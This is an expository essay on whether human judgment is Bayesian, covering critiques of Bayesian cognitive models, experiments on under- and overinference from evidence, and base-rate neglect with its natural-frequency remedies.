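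A modeller of the number game has to list the categories people consider, give each a prior, assume something about where the examples come from and specify how a posterior becomes an answer. Critics argue that these choices largely determine the model's predictions. Matt Jones and Bradley Love wrote in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that Bayes' rule by itself is little more than vote counting, and that many Bayesian models restate older theories about mental mechanisms in new terms. Bowers and Davis added in 2012 that anyone free to adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities can make almost any behaviour look optimal, and that simpler models often predict the data equally well.

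Marcus and Davis (2013) suspected that modellers mainly report tasks on which people do well, and choose whichever of many possible models fits. They questioned, among others, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model of how people predict a poem's length after a friend reads out her favourite line and mentions its number. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had plotted the total lengths that people predicted. A poem with a 32nd line must have at least 32 lines, so some of the agreement between people and the model is automatic. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of lines still to come, people's answers visibly differed from the model's. They also checked the assumption that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, most came from the first or last line, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. A model that includes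 these facts makes quite different predictions.

The film question has a similar flaw. Films earn most of their money early, so a film in cinemas has usually earned most of what it ever will. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in all, so nobody heard $10 million reported as its total so far. Marcus and Davis concluded that people's predictions were too high and not optimal.

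This objection weakens the claim that people's guesses are optimal more than the claim that they know the shape of the distribution. Suppose films tend to have earned 80% of their takings by the time people hear about them, whether the films are small or large. With a power-law prior, the best guess is still a fixed multiple of the takings so far, but the multiple is smaller than 1.5. People used roughly a fixed multiple for films but not for life spans, which is hard to explain unless they know that the two distributions differ. If blockbusters earn their money earlier than other films, the best rule is no longer exactly a fixed multiple, and nobody has shown that people allow for this.

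Marcus and Davis's next case was a word game that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. A speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and can use one word to pick out one of them. "Circle" is a better word than "blue" for the blue circle, because it fits only one object and "blue" fits two. In Frank and Goodman's model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so they would call the blue circle "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A listener who hears "blue", and initially thought each object equally likely, should then give the blue square a probability of 60% and the blue circle 40%. This kind of model fitted people's bets almost perfectly. But decision theory normally has an agent pick the best option every time. Such a speaker would never call the circle "blue", so a listener who heard "blue" would be certain it meant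 the square, and the model would fit badly. Marcus and Davis also criticised the wording of the experiment. It told people in the speaker's position to divide $100 between the words according to how likely they were to use each, which discourages putting everything on one word. They suspected that people who simply had to name the circle would all say "circle".

In a study of intuitive physics, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum asked people whether towers of blocks would fall, and explained the answers by supposing that people apply Newton's laws correctly to slightly blurred perceptions. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam with weights on both sides, which involves the same physics. The model predicted that people would always be right for a wide range of arrangements. But children and many adults make mistakes, for instance by counting the weights and ignoring their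 distance from the middle. This is the hardest of the reanalyses to answer by adjusting an assumption, because blurred perception does not produce that kind of error.

### The modellers' replies

Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in 2011 that the "fundamentalists" were imaginary, and that many Bayesian modellers were already studying the processes by which people might approximate the ideal answer. In response to the charge that nothing could refute a Bayesian account, Griffiths and colleagues distinguished a framework from a model. The germ theory of disease is a framework that no single experiment could refute, but an experiment can refute the claim that a certain germ causes a certain illness. They held that an experiment can likewise refute a Bayesian model of a particular task, while the Bayesian approach as a whole should be judged by whether it keeps producing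 models that predict new results.

They also denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others. Some network models of reading, for instance, assume that a word's readiness for recognition depends on the logarithm of its frequency, an assumption chosen because it fits the data. A Bayesian model derives the effect by treating a word's frequency as its prior probability. On this view, Bayesian models attract criticism for their assumptions partly because modellers have to state them. That is a fair point about other models, but it gives no reason to trust any particular prior.

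Frank defended the word game in a 2014 blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*. He and his colleagues had already used the same choice rule with different data in a 2009 paper, and the 2012 model had no numerical parameters fitted to the answers. At least two groups had also repeated the study and found very similar results. Frank thought the only remaining complaint was that the model had covered a single task, which is a reason to apply it to more tasks. In the published reply, *Relevant and Robust* (2015), Goodman, Frank and colleagues wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that showing behaviour to be optimal under some assumptions does not rule out other reasonable assumptions.

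Marcus and Davis (2015), in *Still searching for principles*, conceded that research on the word game had used one choice rule consistently, but they found no such consistency elsewhere. Two papers from 2013 had people predict the path of a bouncing ball in very similar tasks, yet one used a model that always chose the most probable answer, while the other used a model that chose noisily, with four parameters tuned to the data. Marcus and Davis also examined a study of how infants generalise from a few squeaky toys. How far infants generalise depends on whether they take account of how the experimenter picked the toys. The published model included four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have justified equally well.

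Frank's reply is convincing for the study it concerns, because a rule fixed before the data were collected cannot have been chosen to fit them. It doesn't apply to models whose rules were not fixed in advance. Griffiths and colleagues say that the aim is rarely to prove that people are optimal, and they name the work on everyday predictions as one of the exceptions. Rahnev and Denison quote several claims that sound more general. One, from a 2014 paper that Griffiths co-wrote, is that people seem to act consistently with optimal Bayesian models across many tasks.

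### Giving up the claim of optimality

In 2017, Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers proposed separating two uses of Bayesian models that the dispute had conflated. Modellers can use them as a standard, by working out what an ideal reasoner would do in the real environment and checking whether people do the same. They can also use them purely to describe behaviour, by assuming that people combine some prior with some likelihood and estimating both from the data, without drawing any conclusion about whether people are rational. Frank, who had argued for a more moderate view of optimality, welcomed the proposal in *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), when it was still a manuscript.

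People's answers about pharaohs already fit this description. The belief that pharaohs typically reigned for 30 years is not optimal, but people who hold it can still reason correctly from it. For poems, a descriptive modeller would ask where people think favourite lines come from, and it would no longer matter that most really come first or last. But the modeller then loses the outside check that made the original study impressive, in which public records supplied the priors. If the prior, the likelihood and the response rule can all vary, many combinations will fit the same answers equally well, much as different mixtures of belief and desire can explain the same choice. Tauber and colleagues therefore wanted formal comparisons between models, which penalise a model for being flexible enough to fit anything.

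Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what a successful fit would show. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Rescorla leans towards a realist reading, on which the success of a Bayesian model is a reason to think that something like its priors and updates exists in the mind. Rescorla concentrates on perception and movement, where the evidence is strongest. The modellers Bonawitz and Griffiths make the argument stated in their title, *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models* (2026). In the everyday predictions, for example, a modeller cannot interpret a wide spread of answers to the same question without a view about the mechanism. If people report medians, the spread means that they have different priors, but if each person gives one random draw from the posterior, the same spread would be expected from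 people who all have the same prior.

### What would count against such a model

Marcus and Davis asked modellers to say in advance what would not count as Bayesian performance. For predictions of a total, modellers can do this even if the prior is unknown. Raising t only rules out the smallest totals, so as long as people think they are equally likely to meet a case at any point, their best guess can never go down as t goes up. If people reliably predicted that men of 40 would live to a greater age than men of 60, no prior could explain it, and a defender of the model would have to attribute the result to the failure of another assumption.

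Measuring the prior separately gives a stricter test. If the 35 students had said that pharaohs typically reigned for ten years, the model would have predicted answers below the correct ones and could not have explained why people's answers were too high. People should also use the same prior to answer other questions about the same quantity. Someone whose predictions imply a mean life span of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16 should say that about 17% of men live past 90. If they say half, either their predictions did not come from the prior that the modeller inferred, or they cannot use that prior to answer a different question.

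An experimenter can also change one component and leave the others alone. In the number game, the experimenter could present 16, 8, 2 and 64 either as random examples from the program's category or as guesses by somebody who knew nothing about it. If people were equally confident in powers of two in both cases, the size principle would not explain their confidence. A modeller could still fit both results with a prior that favoured powers of two strongly enough, but that prior would also predict confidence in them after the single example 16, when people are undecided.

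## Changing a belief when evidence arrives

To test everyday predictions, researchers first had to find out what people already knew about films or pharaohs. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving people every number that Bayes' rule needs. In an example that Edwards published in 1968, two urns hold millions of poker chips. One urn is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. The task is to judge how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

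Most people say roughly 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other urn, and the reverse is true of a blue chip, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The two urns were equally likely at the start, so the posterior odds are also about 30 to 1. Someone who answers 70% has updated only as much as a single red chip would justify.

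### Measuring the size of an update

The economist David Grether introduced a simple way to measure such errors in 1980. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and Grether gave each of the two terms a weight:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. If c is below 1, the person underinfers, treating the evidence as weaker than it is, and if c is above 1, the person overinfers. The weight d measures the use of the prior in the same way. When the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so d drops out and any error must come from c. If someone answers 75% to Edwards's question, the posterior odds are 3 and their natural logarithm is 1.10. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 3.39, so c is 1.10/3.39, or about 0.32. The equation describes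 the answer without implying that anyone reached it by weighting logarithms.

Psychologists ran dozens of experiments of this kind between 1964 and 1973, often drawing real chips in front of the participants. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) combined 16 papers from that period and later. Across problems with equal priors, c was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. With Edwards's chips, these values would give answers of about 66% and 78%. After a single draw, people came much closer to the benchmark, with an average c of 0.70, or 0.86 in the paid experiments. People still underinferred when they were paid. Payment may have made them more careful, but the paid experiments could also have differed in other ways.

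The same average c can also come from very different behaviour. In several experiments where people saw one signal at a time, a third to a half did not change their answer after a given signal. A c of 0.5 could therefore describe a group in which everyone responds half as much as they should, or one in which half the people respond fully and the rest don't respond. One study of individuals attributed the underinference to the people who did not change their answers. Other such studies found underinference even after excluding the unchanged answers.

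### The proportion and size of a sample

In problems like Edwards's, with two urns that mirror each other, the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips drawn. Two red chips out of two are exactly as strong evidence as 51 out of 100, because both samples contain two more red chips than blue. Most people find this hard to believe, because 100% red looks far more convincing than 51%.

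Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1972 with two decks of cards. In one deck, two thirds of the cards carried one mark and a third carried another. The other deck had the reverse proportions. Different groups judged samples of different sizes, but in every sample two thirds of the cards carried the first mark.

| Cards with the first mark | Correct probability of the first deck | Median answer |
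|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 of 12 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 of 60 | 99.9999% | 70% |

The median answer was also 70% when five sixths of the cards in each deck had the same mark, instead of two thirds, which makes every card more informative. People could have produced all these answers by reporting roughly the proportion in the sample.

Most later experiments found a milder form of this sample-size neglect. In a 1992 experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, samples ranged from 3 to 33 draws, and people responded to both the proportion and the sample size, but much more to the proportion. Benjamin found the same in the combined data. Doubling a sample without changing the proportion should double the logarithm of the posterior odds, but it multiplied that logarithm by only about 1.33. This is why c falls as samples grow, and why a single value of c cannot describe a person even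 within this one kind of task.

### Why people infer too little

One explanation is that people apply Bayes' rule to mistaken beliefs about samples. They expect large samples to vary more than they do, so they overestimate the chance of drawing eight red chips out of twelve from the mostly blue urn. In a 1968 experiment, Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how likely various samples were, as well as which urn the samples came from. The students' inferences closely matched what Bayes' rule gave when applied to their own mistaken beliefs about samples. This explanation fits the finding about sample size, but it can hardly account for underinference from a single chip, because anyone who knows that an urn is 70% red presumably knows that one draw has a 70% chance of being red.

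Edwards preferred the explanation that people know what each piece of evidence is worth but give it too little weight when they combine it with what they already believe. This can account for people's answers after seeing a single chip. DuCharme objected that people might instead be avoiding extreme answers, and in experiments published in 1970 found that their answers were almost exactly right when the correct probability was between about 27% and 73%, and too moderate outside that range. If people always gave evidence too little weight, their answers would have been too moderate within that range as well.

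Avoidance of extreme answers cannot fully explain the results either. Griffin and Tversky gave people samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. The majority leads by three in each sample, so the correct answer is always about 77%. If people were only avoiding extreme answers, they would have given the same answer each time, but their answers became less extreme as the samples grew. Each explanation therefore accounts for only some of the results.

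Underinference in the laboratory also seemed to conflict with the everyday observation that people jump to conclusions, as Daniel Kahneman later recalled thinking when Tversky told him about the research in 1968. Griffin and Tversky found that people inferred too much from evidence that barely distinguished two sources and too little from evidence that distinguished them sharply. When the first source produced a given result 60% of the time and the second 50%, people who saw ten such results out of twelve gave a median probability of 85% that they came from the first source. The correct answer is 80%. When the second source's rate was 25% instead, the median answer was 90%, although the correct answer is 99.9%.

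### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose a general explanation for this pattern. They assume that people usually know which way a piece of evidence, or signal, should move their beliefs, but are less sure how far. A good poll should raise their estimate of a candidate's chances, for example, but it is hard to say by how much. Someone who knew only the direction would move by the same middling amount every time, which is too much for a weak signal and too little for a strong one. Someone with a rough idea of the signal's strength would do better, but would still adjust that estimate towards a typical strength because they know it is rough.

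They define the strength S of a signal as the size of its log likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. If strengths and people's errors in estimating them follow suitable bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the average perceived strength is

perceived strength = k × S^β

with β between 0 and 1. The more precise people's estimates are, the closer β is to 1. Perceived strength exceeds true strength for weak signals and falls short of it for strong ones, with a single switching point between them.

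To test this, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people one card from either a green or a purple deck and asked how likely it was to have come from each. The decks were equally likely to be used and mirrored each other, so if 55% of the green deck were spades, 55% of the purple deck were diamonds, and someone shown a spade should give green a 55% chance. This percentage is called the signal's precision. Earlier experiments with one draw from such a pair had never used a precision below 60%. This one varied it from almost 50% to about 95%, using decks of 337 or 1,665 cards to make the arithmetic harder.

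People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The best fit was a k of 0.88 and a β of 0.76. With these values, a card that justifies an answer of 55% has an average perceived strength equivalent to 56.5%, and a card that justifies 90% has one equivalent to 83%. People switched from overinferring to underinferring at a precision of about 64%, and at about 68% in a second experiment with 500 people that also varied the prior. They showed no consistent bias between 60% and 67%, and underinferred above that, as in the earlier literature.

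A dislike of answering "50%" does not seem to explain why people overinfer from weak signals, because 96% answered exactly 50% when the two decks were identical. The pattern was stronger among people whose answers varied more from question to question, among those who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking, and in early rounds, all of which should go with rougher estimates of signal strength. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, so people are "approximately Bayesian" in the weaker sense, and the size of their error can be predicted from the evidence.

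### Predicting basketball games

Working out probabilities from a deck of 1,665 cards resembles a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans about hypothetical games in the NBA, the American professional league. The fans saw the score, the time remaining, which team had the ball and each team's probability of winning. They then learned whether the next shot went in and gave a new probability. The benchmark was a website's estimate of these chances, based on past games. A basket is a weak signal of the winner in the first quarter and a much stronger one near the end.

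Fans responded more to late baskets than to early ones, but the difference was too small. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and events in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it. They switched from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter. The best fit was a k of 0.40 and a β of 0.41, so the fans were less sensitive to strength than people in the card experiments.

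The switch also came at a much weaker signal than in the first card experiment. These values put it at a strength of about 0.21, enough to move someone from 50% to 55%, compared with 50% to 64% in the card experiment. This makes sense if people shade their estimates towards what is typical of the setting, since a single basket rarely decides a game. But the theory does not specify what people will regard as typical, so in a new setting it predicts that there will be a switch but not at what signal strength.

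### A test that needs no correct answer

Nobody knows what a perfect Bayesian would have believed about a real game or a stock market, because nobody knows all the information people had. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to test updating without this knowledge. Their test compares the movement in people's beliefs with the reduction in their uncertainty.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is 0.25 when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Suppose a Bayesian believes something with probability p and will hold a new belief q after the next piece of news. The average of q over all the possible news must equal p, since someone who expected to become more confident should be more confident already. The expected movement is therefore

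E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal on average, whatever the news is about and however informative it is. They can differ in any single run of beliefs, so the test needs many runs.

Suppose someone starts at 50%, hears a report that is right 70% of the time, and then learns the truth. Their uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. If movement is measured as the squared change in belief, a Bayesian, who goes to 70% or 30% after the report, moves 0.2², or 0.04. Learning the truth adds 0.3² in 70% of cases and 0.7² in the other 30%, an average of 0.21. The total is 0.25, equal to the fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes to 80% or 20% after the report has an average total of 0.31, because the first jump is larger and there is further to come back when the report is wrong. Someone who goes only to 60% or 40% has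 an average total of 0.23. Average movement greater than the fall in uncertainty is therefore a sign of overreaction, and less movement is a sign of underreaction.

Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, treating the odds as probabilities. They could not measure the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left in the game as a proxy, since news generally becomes more decisive towards the end. In all five sports, the odds moved too much early in the game and too little late in it. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it had with the fans.

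Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gave a similar result. The prices imply probabilities for the level of the index on a future date. Until a few weeks before that date, the probabilities moved back and forth from day to day while uncertainty hardly fell. The pattern reversed about ten trading days before the date.

These results show that the pattern also appears at larger stakes, but they are less direct evidence than the card experiments. A market price is not any one person's belief, and option prices also reflect how much investors fear a fall, although correcting for this made little difference. Time remaining is only a proxy for the strength of the evidence. Giving too little weight to prior beliefs can also produce excess movement, and researchers cannot tell from prices alone which error caused it.

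### The same evidence with a different question

People can respond differently to the same signal depending on what they are asked, so the signal's strength cannot be the only thing that affects their response. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2024, published in *Econometrica* in 2026), Fan, Liang and Peng described firms that were either good or bad. Monthly growth in a firm's share price varied around 100 if the firm was good and around 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, people gave either the probability that the firm was good or a forecast of the next month's growth. The two answers should be the same number, because a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0, or 70.

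When people judged the firm's type, 61% of their answers underreacted and 24% overreacted. When they forecast its growth, 40% underreacted and 54% overreacted. Showing people their own probability while they made the forecast hardly narrowed the gap between the two tasks, so arithmetic does not seem to be the problem. People took different shortcuts in each task. In 30% of the judgements about type, they kept the prior. In the forecasts, 20% of answers were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the firm's type were certain, and another 12% repeated the growth figure people had just seen.

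Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity. A growth figure looks like an answer to a question about growth, but not to one about probability. When the researchers made the figures in the problem more similar to the probability question, people used these shortcuts more often for that question, and the gap shrank. It also shrank when people estimated growth in an earlier month instead of a future one. When someone gives both kinds of answer about the same firm, the answers are incoherent, and no single value of c can describe both.

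Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the number of possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, used bags of coloured balls and varied the number of bags. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted, as in the older experiments. With three, most people overreacted, and both the share who did so and the size of the error continued to rise as the number of bags increased to eleven. In their model, people faced with many possibilities concentrate on the one that best fits the evidence. After a red ball, this is the reddest bag, and people give it too much probability. The model also includes imprecise calculation, which causes underreaction and has the stronger effect when there are only two bags.

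Some of this could be the same insensitivity to strength. Suppose an investor sees an asset's price rise. If the asset is equally likely to be of a type that rises 70% of the time or one that rises 30% of the time, the chance of another rise goes from 50% to 58%. If there are five equally likely types, with chances of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, it goes only to 54%. An investor who moved to 56% in both cases would underreact in the first and overreact in the second. But Ba and colleagues found that imprecise calculation alone explained little once there were three bags, and that the errors for individual bags fitted their account of attention. A model combining the two did considerably better than either alone.

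Each of these accounts could explain why results from the laboratory and the market seemed to conflict. In most urn experiments, people received strong signals and judged which of two possibilities was true. Investors mostly receive weak signals about many possibilities and have to forecast. Because markets differ from urn experiments in all these ways at once, researchers cannot tell from market overreaction alone which difference is responsible, and need experiments that change one thing at a time.

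### When people overlook several things

In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) try to explain these findings together. The strength of a signal usually depends on several features of a problem. In their account, people begin with an expectation, based on experience, of how strong such signals are, and adjust it only as far as they attend to each feature. If people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, this pattern may not hold, because insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another. They may then overreact to both weak and strong signals.

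The decks of cards can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose someone ignores sample size and treats every sample as if it had twelve cards. Two matching cards out of three justify an answer of 67%, but this person treats them like eight out of twelve and answers 94%. Three out of three justify 89%, but the person treats them like twelve out of twelve and is almost certain. The person overreacts to both samples, although the second is much stronger evidence than the first. In an earlier description of the work, Bastianello and Imas linked forecasting to inference in a similar way, comparing the roles of how far ahead a person must forecast and how long changes in the series tend to last to the role of signal strength in an inference.

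This flexibility helps the theory cover more of the evidence, but makes it harder to refute unless researchers measure what people attend to separately from their answers. People also differ in their biases. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated several biases at once for each participant in a laboratory experiment and found large differences, although most of the biases averaged out across the group. The most common was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the same result more likely next time. Allowing for such biases reduced the number of people who appeared to overinfer, so some apparently exaggerated responses to evidence may come from mistaken beliefs about how the evidence arises.

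## Using and neglecting base rates

Most of the urn and card experiments started with two equally likely hypotheses. When one hypothesis is more likely from the start, people can misuse the prior as well as the evidence. Psychologists usually study this with base rates, and the best-known example is the taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1972. In a city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. One night a cab causes an accident and drives off, and a witness says it was blue. A court tests the witness in similar light and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

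The prior odds of blue are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "blue" about a blue cab as about a green one, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%. The cab was probably green, despite the testimony. Benjamin reports that in a study Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1980, only about 10% of the high-school graduates given the problem came close to 41%. The most common answer, given by 36% of them, was 80%. Bayes' rule would give 80% if half of the city's cabs were blue, so these people answered as if they had not been told the base rate.

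The mammography problem has an even lower base rate. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a version in which 1% of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of about 8.3 give a woman who tests positive a 7.8% probability of having cancer. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 doctors estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%.

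The cab problem has one weakness as a test. The answer of 41% assumes that a blue cab is as likely as a green one to cause such an accident, and the problem doesn't say so. Many people who tried it thought the city's mix of cabs was irrelevant. But 80% would be right only if the few blue cabs caused as many accidents as all the green ones, or nearly six times as many per cab, and nothing in the problem suggests that they do.

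### Lawyers and engineers

In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky published a way to detect base-rate neglect without knowing how strong the evidence was. They told one group that some personality sketches had been drawn at random from a set describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They told another group that the set described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

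People may disagree about how much the sketch favours engineering, but this doesn't affect the ratio between the two groups' odds. If the sketch has a likelihood ratio of r, the posterior odds should be r × 70/30 in the first group and r × 30/70 in the second, so the first group's odds should be (7/3)², or about 5.4, times the second group's. Averaged over Jack and four other sketches, the first group gave a probability of 55% that the man was an engineer and the second gave 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. If the second group was right to say 50%, the first should have said 84%.

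People had understood the base rates, since they answered with them when Kahneman and Tversky asked about someone drawn at random and gave no description. But when the description was useless (Dick is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked), the median answer in both groups was 50%. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people were judging by resemblance, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Later experiments have repeatedly found neglect with sketches like Jack's, though it is usually partial. Results with useless sketches are mixed, and in several experiments people went back to the base rate. Neglect is also considerably weaker when people watch the random draw or make it themselves, according to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*.

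### Underusing both the prior and the evidence

In Grether's equation, the weight d measures how much people use the prior, and its correct value is 1. Across the urn-and-chip experiments that Benjamin combined, d averaged 0.60, and 0.43 in those that paid people for accuracy. So people neglect base rates even when a problem has no vivid witness or personality sketch to distract them, though they rarely ignore base rates completely.

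It may seem contradictory that people make too little of the evidence in one set of experiments and too little of the prior in another. It would be if the two weights were shares of a fixed total, but each can fall below 1 on its own. Take someone with a d of 0.60 and a c, the weight on the evidence, of 0.70, which was the average after a single draw. In the cab problem, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 1.39 and the logarithm of the prior odds is −1.73. The person's log odds are then

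0.70 × 1.39 − 0.60 × 1.73 = −0.07

which is a probability of 48%, somewhat above the correct 41%. If the witness had said "green" instead, both terms would point the same way. The correct probability of green would be 96%, and this person would say 88%. Someone who underuses both the prior and the evidence can therefore look rash when they conflict and too cautious when they agree.

A low d also means that evidence in favour of a belief can weaken it. In one of Griffin and Tversky's 1992 experiments, people started with a 90% probability that a sample came from the first of two sources. The first source produced a certain result 60% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. Six such results out of ten should have raised the probability to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Five out of ten favours neither source and should have left the probability at 90%, but the median answer was 60%.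 Apparently the arrival of evidence led people to discount what they already knew. Troutman and Shanteau found a small effect of this kind in 1977 even without new evidence. After people had seen some beads, the experimenter made a "draw" of zero beads and asked again, and the average probability dropped from 69.9% to 66.9%.

When evidence arrives bit by bit, each belief serves as the prior for the next, so a person with a d below 1 discounts old evidence again at every step. The average d in such experiments is 0.88, which is much closer to 1, but after eight beads the first would still have only about 41% of the weight of the last (0.88⁷). *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, by Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, tested this in two online studies by showing people the same beads in opposite orders. As the model predicts, recent beads influenced people more, and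 so did beads that contradicted what they already believed. Two people who see the same beads in different orders can therefore end up with different beliefs, which Bayes' rule does not allow in this task.

### Counting women instead of multiplying percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that the percentages caused much of the trouble. They imagined an old doctor in a society without writing, who knows only the cases she has seen, and rewrote the problems as counts of the sort she might remember. In the mammography problem, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. Of all the women who test positive, how many have cancer? With percentages, the sum is

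(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096)

and with counts it is

8 / (8 + 95)

Both give 7.8%. Using the counts avoids the multiplications because they have already been done: 8 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80, and 95 is 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.096, rounded. The counts also include the base rate, since false alarms far outnumber true ones only because far more of the women are healthy. A doctor who remembers only the 8 and the 95 can therefore get the right answer without remembering the base rate.

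Counts of this kind, which start from one population and divide it step by step, are called natural frequencies. Other frequencies lack this advantage. Suppose a leaflet says that 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, that 800 in 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 women without cancer test positive. A reader who calculates 800 / (800 + 96) gets 89%, which is wrong because it ignores the base rate. To get the right answer, the reader would first have to multiply 800 by the proportion of women who have cancer and 96 by the proportion who do not.

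In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, people reasoned in a Bayesian way in 16% of the standard problems with probabilities and 46% of those with natural frequencies, or 50% when the natural-frequency wording was shorter. Later research found less success overall. McDowell and Jacobs presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of such studies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). In the full version, published in 2017, 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% solved those with natural frequencies, so about three quarters failed even with natural frequencies.

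### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation is evolutionary. People and other animals have always learned how often things happen by meeting them one at a time, whereas percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. So if the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference, it should work on counts. On this ecological account, people who fail with percentages can still do Bayesian inference, just as a calculator that gives wrong answers when given binary numbers can still multiply.

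The rival nested-sets account is that counts help because they make it easy to see which groups are inside others. For example, a reader can picture the 8 women with cancer inside the group of 103 who test positive. On this account, people work out the answer by ordinary deliberate thought, and any presentation that makes the groups equally clear should help as much. The calculation is easier with natural frequencies on both accounts, so the improvement alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

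Some researchers therefore tried to keep the nested groups and remove the frequencies. Girotto and Gonzalez described a single person, Mary, and stated how many "chances" out of 10 she had of showing a symptom, and how many of those chances were of having the disease. People did well, which seemed to favour nested sets. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, reply that 3 chances out of 10 is effectively a frequency. In a later experiment, Brase gave people this wording and then asked how they had understood it. Those who had thought of the chances as frequencies did better than those who had thought of them as probabilities. Brase also found that pictures with one icon per case helped more than overlapping circles, which show the groups but not the individuals in them.

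Brase and Hill conclude that the ecological account is clearly better, but the evidence seems too weak to show that. People chose for themselves how to read "chances", so those who were better at such problems may have been more likely to think of frequencies. Rows of icons also show how large each group is, which a reader needs to know under either account.

If an evolved procedure handles counts automatically, skill at deliberate reasoning should make little difference to how well people use them. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, found that this skill does predict performance. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Both results fit the nested-sets account more easily than the evolutionary one. People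 may still be good at learning from cases they meet one by one, because the students only read about such cases.

### Statistics that have a place in the story

Researchers can also keep the percentages and change the story around them. In 2007, Krynski and Tenenbaum argued that people reason with a model of what causes what, and use a statistic properly once they can fit it into that model. In the mammography problem, cancer causes positive tests. The base rate is how often this cause is present, and the 80% is how reliably it produces a positive result. But the 9.6% refers to positive results for which the story gives no cause, so people may misread it or leave it out. More people answered correctly when Krynski and Tenenbaum supplied the missing cause by saying that some healthy women have a harmless cyst that can look like a tumour. The question then becomes which of two causes produced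 the result, and the answer depends on how common each is.

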